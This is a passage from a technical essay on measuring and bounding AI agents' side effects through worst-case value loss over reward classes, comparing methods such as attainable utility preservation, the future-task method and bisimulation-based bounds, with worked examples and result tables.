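For bounded rewards, the distance is the total variation distance, which adds up the surpluses. The first step contributes 1−γ, because the agent is then in different states, and each link between the groups contributes γ/(nm). The worst-case loss is

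(1 − γ) + γ · c/(nm)

where c is the largest number of links that can run between the groups. An efficient method for computing the worst-case loss in every finite world would therefore solve every maximum cut problem too. The same world makes the problem hard for linear and Lipschitz rewards if each final state has its own feature. It does not rule out efficient methods for rewards with only two or three features.

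### Exact methods for small worlds

The designers only need to check the nondominated policies, which are those optimal for at least one reward in the class, rather than every corner of K_∅. This is enough because the worst reward belongs to the class, and the behaviour p that it singles out is optimal for it. The designers compute the distance from each nondominated policy to K_a, and the largest distance is the worst-case loss.

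Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, give a method for listing them. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the space of rewards, and flat boundaries separate the regions. The algorithm starts with any reward, finds its optimal policy, works out the boundaries of that policy's region, steps across each one, and repeats this until it finds no new policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. In randomly generated worlds with five actions, there were far fewer of these than deterministic policies:

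| States | Dimensions of the reward class | Deterministic policies | Nondominated policies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 31 |
| 32 | 3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 716 |
| 64 | 3 | 5.4 × 10⁴⁴ | 1,252 |
| 64 | 4 | 5.4 × 10⁴⁴ | 10,697 |

Calculating about 10,700 distances is easily done. But the number of policies grew more than eightfold when the number of dimensions rose from three to four, and the class of all bounded rewards has one dimension per state.

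Oh and Kim also tried an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the space of rewards and collects only the policies found along them. They tested it on a related problem, finding the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. In the largest worlds, it took about 33 seconds and 842 policies to get within 1% of the correct answer. For value loss, an incomplete list of policies gives only a lower bound, because a missing policy may be further from K_a than any on the list.

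The other exact approach is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use it to compute the maximum regret of a fixed policy, and Huan Xu gives a similar program. It can be adapted to value loss. If the no-op leads to state u and the action to state v, the computer chooses a reward R from the class, two value functions U and W, and a number z(s, b) that is 0 or 1 for each state s and action b. It maximises

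(1 − γ) · (U(u) − W(v))

subject to, for all s and b,

W(s) ≥ R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b) · W(s′)

U(s) ≤ R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b) · U(s′) + M · (1 − z(s, b))

and, in every state, the z(s, b) must add up to 1. The first inequality prevents W from falling below the true optimal value. The second prevents U from exceeding the value of some actual policy. The action with z = 1 is the one this policy takes, and for all other actions the large constant M makes the inequality harmless. For rewards between 0 and 1, M = 1/(1−γ) is large enough.

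The program needs a whole-number variable for every state–action pair after the no-op. With five actions, that is 150 variables for 30 states and 10,000 for 2,000 states. Regan and Boutilier found that this part of their method took almost all of the computing time.

They therefore tried letting z take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The objective value of that program is a poor estimate. With two actions, for instance, setting both z's to ½ loosens the limit on U by half of the largest conceivable value. But the program still selects a reward from the class, and the designers can compute the loss under that reward exactly. In Regan and Boutilier's regret problem, the reward selected in this way usually came close to the worst one. Since its true loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, it gives a valid lower bound. (The same is true of any reward the designers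 test.)

### Bounding the distance from inside and outside

Tests of individual rewards also contain the information for an upper bound. For a single untested reward, the tested optimal values supplied a ceiling and the stored policies a floor. The same two ingredients can bound the loss for the whole class:

- Each optimal value after the no-op puts K_∅ on one side of a flat boundary. Several of these ceilings together enclose K_∅ in a larger outer set.
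- The optimal policy after the action produces a point in K_a. All mixtures of such points form an inner set, which lies inside K_a.

The worst-case loss is the largest distance from a point of K_∅ to K_a. Replacing K_∅ with an outer set that contains it cannot reduce this maximum, and replacing K_a with an inner set contained in it cannot bring the closest substitute nearer. So the largest distance from a point of the outer set to the inner set is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for the whole class.

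In the widget workshop, the tested rewards "red" and "blue" both have zero loss, so the AUP penalty is zero. After the no-op, each reward has an optimal value of 1. Since neither feature can be negative, the outer set is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). After the action, the two optimal policies produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the inner set is the line segment between them. The corner (1, 1) is 1/√2 from the segment, and no point of the square is further away. The bound for linear rewards is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is exactly the worst-case loss.

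This also works with more features. In the example with ten kinds of widget and metal for only one after the action, all ten single-feature tests show zero loss. The ten ceilings still allow the point with all ten widgets, but every mixture of the ten policies makes only one widget on average. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the bound is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is exactly the loss for the average of the ten features.

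With few tests, the bound can also be far too high. Suppose the workshop had only enough metal for one widget from the start, and the action just moves the metal to another shelf, so the true loss is zero. The tests of "red" and "blue" still give the same ceilings and policies as before, so the bound is again 0.707. Two more tests correct this: "red plus blue" has an optimal value of 1, which removes (1, 1) from the outer set, and "minus red minus blue" has an optimal value of −1, which removes (0, 0). Only the segment is left, and the bound falls to zero.

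The designers can let the bound itself choose the next test:

1. Find the point p of the outer set that is furthest from the inner set.
2. Take the reward R that separates p most strongly from the inner set, and compute its optimal values and policies after both the no-op and the action.
3. The loss under R is a lower bound. If it equals the upper bound, stop.
4. Otherwise add the new ceiling and the new policy, and start again.

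In the original workshop, p = (1, 1) leads to the reward with weights (1, 1)/√2, whose loss is 0.707. The two bounds meet after three tests, whereas a cover with δ = 0.05 needed at least 400. (If the search starts with the equally distant corner (0, 0), it takes one test more.)

The volume argument for covers also limits how many tests the procedure needs. Suppose R is within δ of a reward R′ tested earlier, and every point of the outer set has length at most 1. Then the ceiling for R′ limits the score of p under R to V_R′(after ∅) + δ, and the stored policy for R′ scores at least V_R′(after a) − δ under R. The upper bound is therefore at most 2δ above the loss already measured for R′. While the gap between the bounds exceeds 2δ, every new reward must lie more than δ from all earlier ones, and only a limited number of such rewards fit into the class, though that number can be enormous.

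Step 1 also requires going through the corners of the outer set. A box has only two faces per feature, but its number of corners doubles with each added feature, as Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) point out in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Ten features give 1,024 corners, and 30 give about a billion. This is still a large improvement over |A|^|S|, because the number of corners depends on the number of features rather than states. The step works best for linear rewards with few features, whereas for the class of all bounded rewards, each state is in effect a feature.

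Sadraddini and Tedrake's method avoids using the corners. It tests whether one polytope lies inside another when both are projections of sets described by inequalities, as sets of feature averages are. A linear program searches for a single linear rule that maps every point of the first set's description to a suitable point of the second's. Finding such a rule proves that the first polytope lies inside the second, but failing to find one leaves the question open, since a more complicated rule might exist.

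For value loss, the rule would assign to each behaviour after the no-op a substitute after the action, and the program would minimise the largest gap. In the workshop, the rule keeps "red" and "blue" as they are and replaces "both" with a coin flip. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, this gives a bound of ½, which is exact. The program has a variable for each pair of inequalities, one from each set. With five actions, that means at least 22,500 variables for 30 states and at least 100 million for 2,000 states. In Sadraddini and Tedrake's own examples with projections of boxes, using only linear rules reduced accuracy very little.

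Kim and colleagues prove a related bound on how far an expert's behaviour could fall short of optimal under any reward consistent with demonstrations by imperfect people. The bound is the distance from the expert's state-action visits to those of some mixture of the demonstrators, plus the amount by which the demonstrators may fall short. As in the inner set, mixtures of a few known policies stand in for an untested behaviour.

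Zahavy and colleagues, in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, choose tests in a similar loop for a different aim. They find the linear reward on which the best policy in their current set scores worst, train a new policy for that reward and add it to the set. They prove that the worst-case score rises in every round until no single new policy could raise it. On a ten-by-ten grid with items to collect, four policies chosen this way reached an average score of 0.1 on 500 random rewards. It took seven to nine policies to reach the same score when they were trained on one feature at a time or on random rewards.

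Their worst reward is not very informative about lost options, though. If every state has its own feature and there are d features, no set of policies can guarantee a score above −1/√d. This bound comes from a reward that punishes all states equally, under which no action causes any value loss. Looking for the largest difference between two optimal values avoids this problem but is harder, whereas Zahavy and colleagues only have to solve a convex minimisation problem to find each new reward.

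### A distance between states

A different upper bound compares states instead of policies, and the designers can compute it without testing any rewards. Let d(s, t) be the largest difference between the rewards of states s and t that the class allows. For bounded rewards this is 1 for any two different states. For linear rewards with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 it is the feature distance ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖, and for Lipschitz rewards it is L times that. The state distance D is the solution of

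D(s, t) = d(s, t) + γ · max over b of W_D(P(· | s, b), P(· | t, b))

Here P(· | s, b) is the distribution of the next state after action b in state s. W_D is the Wasserstein distance with D(x, y), instead of the feature distance, as the cost of moving probability from x to y. The claim is that no reward in the class has optimal values at s and t that differ by more than D(s, t). The proof improves a crude bound step by step:

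1. Start with D(s, t) = d_max/(1−γ) for any two different states, where d_max is the largest value of d, and with D(s, s) = 0. This is a valid bound, because no reward in the class varies by more than d_max and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ).
2. Suppose D is a valid bound. Let b be the best action in s for some reward R, and let the agent in t take b as well. Then V_R(s) − V_R(t) is at most R(s) − R(t), plus γ times the difference between the expected optimal values of the next states.
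3. The first part is at most d(s, t). For the second, pair up the next states according to the cheapest way of moving the probability. Within each pair the optimal values differ by at most D, so the expected values differ by at most W_D.
4. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore a valid bound too. Swapping s and t covers the opposite sign.

Repeating the calculation never raises the bound, and each round multiplies the bound's distance from the solution by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds reduce that distance to at most 1% of its starting value. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the designers can stop after any round. If the no-op leads to u and the action leads to v, the value loss is at most (1−γ) · D(u, v) for every reward in the class.

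Each round requires one Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and every action. With five actions, that is about 2,200 distances for 30 states and about ten million for 2,000 states. In a deterministic world, each distance is a single table entry.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced distances of this kind, known as bisimulation metrics, in 2004. They wanted to identify states that behave alike under a given reward, for example to merge them and make planning easier. Their metric uses the difference in that reward between two states. Replacing this difference with the largest one the class allows makes the bound hold for every reward in the class.

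For the speck of dust that shifts every state's features by 0.001, the equation becomes D = 0.001 + γ · D for each pair of clean and dusty states. The bound on the loss is then 0.001 for Lipschitz rewards with L = 1, as it should be. In the workshop, the bound is 1 for all three classes. That is exact for bounded and Lipschitz rewards but too high for linear ones, which lose at most 0.707. The bound cannot be lower for linear rewards with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 because they have the same d as Lipschitz rewards with L = 1, so it must also hold for those Lipschitz rewards, which can lose 1.

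The bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. Suppose a robot walks round a circuit of ten positions for ever, and the action puts it one position ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It still visits every position in the same order, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the value loss is at most 1−γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. But the robot's position differs at every step from what it would have been, so the state distance adds a difference of 1 each time, and the bound on the loss is 1.

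The equation in effect lets an adversary choose a new reward function at each step, one that always assigns 1 to the position the robot would have occupied and 0 to the one it does occupy. Regan and Boutilier reject calculating regret step by step because, they say, this freedom would give the adversary too much power. Their mixed-integer program limits the adversary to one reward function for all steps.

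The designers can easily repair part of this weakness by replacing D(s, t) with a smaller bound wherever another method gives one, since Step 2 of the proof works for any valid bound. For example, the robot can reach its original position in nine steps, so the return argument limits its loss to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086.

They can also let the agent in t respond to each action with whichever action brings it closest, instead of the same one. The resulting distance depends on direction, and it bounds losses but not gains. It helps when, for example, the action has turned the robot around, so that "left" now does what "right" did before.

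### Regret, questions and small sets of policies

Most research on planning with uncertain rewards looks for one policy with a low maximum regret. Huan Xu gives a small example with two actions, where the first has a reward between 0 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. The second action has the higher guaranteed reward, but its regret can be as high as 2. Flipping a coin between them limits the regret to 1.

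The worst-case loss is related to value loss. It can be bounded by comparing a single policy after the action with the best policy after the no-op for each reward. If the single policy falls short by at most ε for every reward in the class, the worst-case loss is at most ε, because the agent could always follow that policy. In the original workshop, flipping a coin between red and blue falls short by at most 0.707, which matches the exact worst-case loss.

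This bound is generally too high, because value loss is defined so that the agent can learn the reward before choosing a policy. For example, if the metal only moves to another shelf, no options are lost, but the coin flip still falls short by 0.707 for an owner who likes red widgets and dislikes blue ones.

Regret also has an easy case that value loss lacks. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its regret is convex in the reward and reaches its maximum at a corner of the reward class. If the class has few corners, Huan Xu's method can find the best randomised policy with a single linear program. Value loss is the difference between two optimal values and need not be convex, so the worst reward can lie between the corners, as it does between "red" and "blue".

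*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to value loss. A rescue team prepares k plans for several possible layouts of a disaster area, learns the true layout just before it starts, and then picks the most suitable one. The layouts may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. Finding the best set of deterministic plans is NP-hard even for k = 1. The paper's exact algorithm divides the possible solutions into groups, calculates the lowest regret each group could contain, and discards those that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

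On all their benchmarks, adding a second plan reduced regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. This is encouraging for the inner set, which also uses a few stored policies in place of a huge number of possible ones. However, their benchmarks contain finite lists of environments, while a reward class contains infinitely many rewards.

If the upper bound stays too high, the designers can also make the class smaller by asking people about the true reward. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" They choose the questions that seem most likely to reduce the maximum regret, and find that good policies often require only a rough idea of the reward. Zhang, Durfee and Singh applied the same principle to side effects in 2018. Their agent does not know which features of its surroundings the user would mind it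 changing and can ask about only a few, so it picks the questions that minimise its maximum regret.

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, the agent has to estimate them first, and reward-free exploration is suited to this. If the resulting model gives every normalised optimal value in the class to within η, the designers have to add 2η to any upper bound, as they do with learned values.

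## How does the future-task method's choice of tasks compare?

For all of these bounds, designers have to choose a reward class or a task distribution. Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind proposed a simple choice in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room cannot put flowers in it afterwards. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, the broken vase would not matter. The method therefore uses rewards for possible future tasks as its auxiliary rewards.

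### One goal state per task

Each future task has one goal state. The agent earns 1 when it reaches this state, which ends the task, and nothing before that. If the best policy takes N_i(s) steps to get from state s to the i-th goal, the task's optimal value is

V_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)]

where γ^N counts as zero if the agent never arrives. At γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90. If the agent can stay in the goal state, this is also the normalised value of a reward that pays 1 there at every step. (The reward behind the return bound for reversible actions is one of these tasks, with the state after the no-op as its goal.)

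Every state has the same probability of being the goal, so the task distribution is F(i) = 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. While the agent works on its current task, it receives an extra reward in each state s:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · V_i(s)

The sum is the average discounted chance of success on a future task. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1−γ otherwise, because the researchers treat 1−γ as the probability that the task stops at any given step. Future tasks have weight β, which the researchers set to the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. The value of β matters whenever a task uses something up. A reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* asked whether an agent that might need its eggs for a cake later would ever make breakfast, and it would not if β were high enough.

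In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described the future-task method, AUP and her earlier relative reachability method as variations of the same idea. Reaching a particular state is a special case of scoring well on a reward function. The methods differ in which rewards they use and in what they compare the agent's situation with.

### Events that would have happened anyway

This extra reward rewards an agent for stopping other people from using things up, which the researchers call an interference incentive. If someone is about to eat a piece of sushi, for example, the agent has a reason to take it away, because eating it would make every future task that involves it impossible. The researchers' minimal example has two states, A and B, either of which could be the goal. Doing nothing moves the agent permanently from A to B, while a deliberate action keeps it in A, from which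 it can still reach either state. Doing nothing is the best policy only if B is at least 1/(1−γ) times as likely to be the goal as A, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. If the two are equally likely, the agent always interferes by staying in A.

To prevent this, the future-task method adds a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that has followed it since the start of the episode. The real agent heads for the goal from its current state s, and the reference agent from its own state s′. Whichever arrives first waits, and the real agent earns its reward only when both are there. A task that would have become impossible anyway therefore has zero value, and the value of any other task is E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))].

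In a deterministic world, with n steps to the goal from s and n′ from s′, this value is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. We can rewrite it as

min(γ^n, γ^n′) = γ^n′ − max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

γ^n′ depends only on the reference agent, so the agent cannot influence it. The other term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. So in a deterministic world, the agent's penalty is in effect the mean value loss over all goal tasks, with gains counted as zero. The researchers also prove that in such a world, following the baseline policy is optimal for an agent without a current task.

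Equivalent penalties can still have different weights. According to DeepMind's *Side effects penalties*, the code released with both papers, the relative reachability paper applies the full penalty at every step of an unfinished task, while the future-task paper multiplies it by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the full penalty is 100 times as large as the scaled one until the task ends, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly.

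The proof fails when the environment is random. Suppose that from the baseline state a goal takes either one step or 101 steps to reach, with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, an agent that does nothing expects a discounted reward of only 0.52 from this task, because its random outcomes are independent of the reference agent's and both agents have to reach the goal. If it first moves to a state where the goal is certainly one step away, it expects 0.68. It therefore has a reason to move even though nobody asked it to do anything. The researchers suggest giving both agents the same random outcomes, which is easy in a simulator with a fixed random seed, but they do not know how to do this in the real world.

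The argument also relies on a baseline that the agent cannot influence. AUP compares each action with a one-step pause, and the state after the pause depends on what the agent did earlier. The researchers illustrate the problem with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. AUP can penalise opening the door if it simulates the consequences, but the agent incurs this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, a pause leaves it open, so the broken vase becomes the default outcome and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The broken vase would still count as a loss if the baseline were the agent never having acted.

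That baseline has its own weakness, which AUP showed on the Offset level. The agent gains by putting the rescued vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. The researchers would solve this by making the task reward cover every state in which the vase is intact. Krakovna told AXRP that no existing baseline satisfied her. A world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been active.

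### Results on five boards

The researchers tested the method on small boards. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Box is the level that the AUP studies call Options, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner. In Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3, the agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way.

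The experiments compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with a reversibility reward, which amounts to a single future task of returning to the starting state. The figures are per-episode averages of interference in Sushi and of side effects in the other environments.

| Board | No extra reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact values, no baseline | Future tasks, exact values, baseline | Future tasks, learned values, no baseline | Future tasks, learned values, baseline |
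|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward fails when completing the task makes it impossible to return to the starting state. In Box, the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, and in Soko-coin the coins disappear when the agent collects them. The agent therefore loses no further reward by wedging a box in a corner. Goal tasks for many different states still distinguish a box that can move from one that cannot.

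With exact values and a baseline, the method had a perfect score on four boards. But exact values require the distance between every pair of states, and on Soko-coin-3 these distances didn't fit in the available memory. The alternative is to estimate the values with a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal as input and condenses each to five numbers before combining them. Agents with learned values still caused 12% of the unpenalised agent's side effects in Vase, 22% in Box, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3.

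These results have the same limitation as the early AUP experiments. On each board, the researchers scored a side effect they had picked in advance, and they did not test the agents on new reward functions.

### Ten goals at a time

Averaging over every state takes a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate the average with a sample of ten future tasks. In their pseudocode, the agent draws new tasks at every step, though their description of the experiments doesn't say how often the tasks change. AUP instead draws its auxiliary rewards once and keeps them throughout training.

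Suppose an action makes some share of the states unreachable. The probability that ten random goals include at least one of them is

- 65% if the action removes 10% of states,
- 9.6% if it removes 1%,
- 1% if it removes 0.1%.

If the set of goals is fixed, any goal it misses stays missing throughout training. In the last case, 99 out of 100 agents could cause the damage without any penalty, and the remaining one would be penalised 0.1 each time. If the agent instead draws new goals at every step, one draw in 100 lowers the sample average by 0.1, so every agent receives an average penalty of 0.001. A learning algorithm that sees enough draws optimises the true average over all goals. Redrawing also removes the selection problem that weakens statistical guarantees for AUP, because the agent has no fixed sample to exploit, but it doesn't make the average penalty larger.

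The learned version does not sample tasks from the uniform distribution. At each transition, the network trains on ten goals from a store of 100 states the agent has encountered. Each time the agent encounters a state that is not in the store, that state has a 0.01 probability of being added. The network therefore never trains on goals the agent has not visited, and it rarely trains on goals the agent seldom visits. For example, an agent that avoids a dangerous corner of the board will learn little about what it could lose there.

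### What does losing half the options cost?

Goal tasks and AUP's random rewards both come from a uniform distribution, but they lead to very different values for lost options. Suppose the agent can reach 1,000 permanent end states after the no-op and only some of them after the action. We again ignore travel time, and we count only these end states as goals.

The loss on a goal task is 1 if the action removes its goal and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the share of end states that the action removes. For random rewards, the highest reward among n states averages n/(n+1), as in the room with ten objects. If 500 of 1000 states remain, the average loss is 1000/1001 − 500/501, or about 0.001.

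| End states lost, out of 1,000 | Average loss over goal tasks | Average loss over random rewards | Largest loss of any reward between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 1 |

The damage affects random rewards and goal tasks equally often, so ten random rewards are as likely as ten goals to include an affected one. But the agent loses all the reward from a task whose goal is gone, while under a random reward it can still go to the next-best state.

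Designers could try to compensate with a larger λ in the AUP penalty, but with random rewards, the penalty for losing 999 states is about 500 times the penalty for losing 500. A λ large enough for the loss of half the agent's options to affect its choices would also stop it from taking actions that lose nearly all of them, including finishing a task that ends the episode. In the 2019 gridworlds, agents with λ above 1 already failed to finish their tasks. With goal tasks, the penalty for losing 999 states is only twice the penalty for losing 500.

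Goal tasks can penalize large damage too little compared with small damage. In the room with ten breakable objects, breaking one removes half of the 1,024 configurations, for an average loss of 0.5. A fire that destroys all ten causes a loss of 0.999. The researchers fault the reversibility reward for treating a broken egg and a burning kitchen alike, but goal tasks in this room penalize the fire only about twice as much as the egg. If the agent's task requires breaking five objects, only 1/32 of the configurations remain, and needlessly breaking a sixth adds just 1/64, or 0.016, to the loss.

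Similarly, in Soko-coin-3, only about an eighth of the states are still reachable once the agent has collected all three coins, so what happens to the boxes can affect at most that eighth. Errors in learned values can easily hide a difference this small, which may be one reason the learned version did worst on that board.

The average also depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state records whether a permanent speck of dust is present, the number of configurations doubles. Causing the speck then makes half of them unreachable and brings the same penalty as breaking a vase. Krakovna told AXRP that the state description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. She hoped designers could take the relevant features from what an agent learns while doing household tasks, but had not tried it. She also suggested giving more weight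 to tasks that are more likely or more important to people. The uniform distribution weights tasks oddly, since half of its goals in the room with ten objects require any given object to be broken.

### Do complex tasks decompose into goals?

Real tasks are often more complicated than reaching one state, but the researchers expect goal tasks to be enough because complex tasks can often be broken down. In their example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that involves both. Whether this works depends on how much of the world a goal describes.

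The loss in the widget workshop doesn't show up if each goal describes only one feature, such as "have a red widget", just as it didn't show up with the auxiliary rewards "red" and "blue". A goal state in the future-task method describes the whole configuration, so having both widgets is one of the goals. If the three end states are equally likely goals, the average loss is 1/3.

The same distinction bears on another reviewer's objection to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue. This is a serious problem if each goal concerns a single statue, because ten such goals drawn from 100 statues miss a given statue 90% of the time. If each goal instead specifies the condition of every statue, a given statue must be intact in half of the possible goals, so ten goals almost always include one that requires it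 to be intact. But 100 statues have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, far too many to compute exact values, and a typical goal requires the robot to smash about 50 statues.

If the designers can compute the exact average over all states, it even yields a guarantee for every reward between 0 and 1. The derivation takes three steps and assumes that the no-op leads to a single state u:

1. Suppose the average loss over the |S| goal tasks is ε, with gains counted as zero. The losses then add up to |S| · ε, so no single goal task can lose more than that.
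2. One of the goals is u itself. The loss on this task is 1−ρ, where ρ is the expected discount for getting back to u after the action.
3. By the return bound, no reward between 0 and 1 loses more than 1−ρ. The worst-case loss over the whole class is therefore at most |S| · ε.

So preserving every goal task preserves every more complex task with bounded rewards. But the factor |S| makes the guarantee very demanding. In a world with 1,000 states, guaranteeing a worst-case loss of at most 0.1 requires an average loss of at most 0.0001. If the agent cannot return to u, that goal alone contributes 1/|S| to the average, so the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. No smaller factor would work for goal tasks in general, because the loss can be total for one goal and zero for the others. A sample of ten goals provides no such guarantee, because it will usually omit u.

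When outcomes are random, an action can lower the value of a complex task without lowering the value of any goal that makes it up. Suppose that after the no-op, a machine in the workshop produces one widget and a coin flip decides its colour. After the action, the agent can choose the colour, but half the time the machine fails and produces nothing. The goals "red" and "blue" are each worth 0.5 in both cases, and the value of ending up with nothing rises from 0 to 0.5, so none of the three end states loses value. But an owner who likes either colour is certain to get a widget after the no-op and gets one only half the time after the action. The loss shows up only in goals such as standing in front of the old machine before the coin lands, which carry very little weight in a large world.

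### When is the average the right quantity?

The average drop is the right quantity to control in the correction game, where the agent learns the true reward with probability p at each step, provided that the designers know the true distribution. Turner and colleagues also prove a version of this result that needs no baseline. Before the correction, the agent should maximise

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

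with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. Both expectations run over the task distribution D. They describe the future-task method as approximately the special case in which D is uniform over rewards that pay 1 in a single state.

An optimal agent in this game may still ruin a rare reward completely. Suppose an action saves effort worth 0.01 but eliminates one of 1,000 equally likely goals, for an average loss of 0.001, so the agent should take it. If the probability that the owners want that goal is actually 30%, the expected loss is 0.3 and taking the action is a mistake. The theorem doesn't prevent this mistake, because it takes D as given.

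Neither uniform distribution contains any information about the current task. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, every state has the same average reward, 1/|S|, and the first term of R′ is constant. That term is also constant if each state's reward is an independent random number, because the average is again the same for every state. Turner and colleagues prove that the best agent then only keeps its options open. Both methods get the current task from a separate reward, so they do not solve this game exactly. The weights also differ, since p determines how much the future counts in the theory, whereas the future-task researchers raise β as far as the current task allows.

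*Attainable Utility Preservation* describes AUP's random goals as having maximum entropy and containing no information about what people want. One could say the same about uniformly random goal states, but the two distributions differ by a factor of 500 in the loss they assign to removing half of 1,000 end states, so "uniform" does not identify a single neutral choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify but consider existing methods reasonably insensitive to it. The table of losses supports this view for actions that remove nearly all options, since both distributions give a loss of at least 0.5 when a single end state remains, but not for actions that remove fewer.

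### Other people's tasks

Both methods ask what the agent itself could still do. If it locks a door to which only it has the key, its own options are intact while everyone else's have shrunk. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own future tasks with a finite set of value functions that other agents might have, each with a probability. These agents may have different abilities and need not act optimally. When the acting agent finishes, it receives a bonus that depends on how well the others could do from there. They compare several ways of combining the value functions, and illustrate three of them with agents who enter a board from different places and want to play with a doll:

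- With the average over all value functions, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of the others.
- With the lowest value among all functions of positive probability, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest walk.
- With the average after capping each value at its starting level, so that improvements earn nothing, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one agent.

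A further rule looks at the agent with the lowest expected value, as a measure of fairness.

The second rule comes closest to a class-wide guarantee, since it uses the lowest value under any possible value function, however improbable that function is. But it protects this minimum rather than limiting the largest loss. Suppose one possible owner gets nothing whatever the agent does. The minimum is then zero from the start, and it stays at zero if another owner's value falls from 1 to 0.2. The capped average does measure losses, but like the AUP penalty, it can stay low when one large loss is averaged with many small ones.

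None of these rules uses the largest drop, the maximum of V(before) − V(after) over all the value functions. This is easy to compute for a finite list, and it would detect the second owner's loss. The probabilities would then matter only for deciding which value functions to include. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution, and they note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The largest drop would be especially sensitive to scale, because an owner with rewards ten times as large would have losses ten times as large.

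## Which reward class should a guarantee cover?

A class-wide guarantee requires designers to specify a class of reward functions. Enlarging the class cannot lower the worst-case loss, because the maximum is then taken over more rewards. If the class includes almost any goal, the guarantee will forbid harmless actions, but a narrow class may leave out the goal that matters.

### All rewards between 0 and 1

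Suppose that after the no-op the agent could stay for ever in some set of states, and that the action puts all of these states out of reach. The reward that pays 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere has a normalised value of 1 after the no-op and 0 after the action. The worst-case loss over all rewards between 0 and 1 is therefore 1, however trivial the change. A robot that cracks an egg causes the same worst-case loss as one that burns down the kitchen. (The change does have to be permanent. If the robot leaves a footprint in snow that will melt within 100 steps anyway, the worst-case loss at γ = 0.99 is at most 0.63.)

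A guarantee with any tolerance below 1 therefore bans every action of this kind, including those the task requires, such as cracking eggs for an omelette. If the state includes a permanent log of the robot's actions, it bans every action except the no-op, because any other action makes the states with "did nothing" in the log unreachable.

The designers can relax the ban by leaving the log out of the state description. But a reward on states can depend only on details in that description, so this also excludes every reward that depends on the log. Choosing a coarser state description therefore narrows the class of rewards that the guarantee covers.

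### Linear and Lipschitz classes

Suppose the designers describe a kitchen with two features, the share of a dozen eggs that is intact and the share of the kitchen that is undamaged. They consider linear rewards whose weights have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The worst-case loss is then 1/12 for cracking one egg and 1 for burning down the kitchen. This class distinguishes the two accidents, but none of its rewards depends on the cat, so the worst-case loss is zero if the robot lets the cat escape for good.

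With a Lipschitz class, the designers can measure the distance between whole states instead of listing a few features, but they have to decide what the distance should be. Two plausible choices are the cost of replacing whatever differs, as a share of the $30,000 it would cost to replace everything, and the share of the kitchen's 200 objects that differ. Suppose an egg costs $0.30 and another cat $300. With L = 1, the worst-case losses are:

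| Permanent change | All rewards between 0 and 1 | Linear in eggs and kitchen | Lipschitz, replacement cost | Lipschitz, number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
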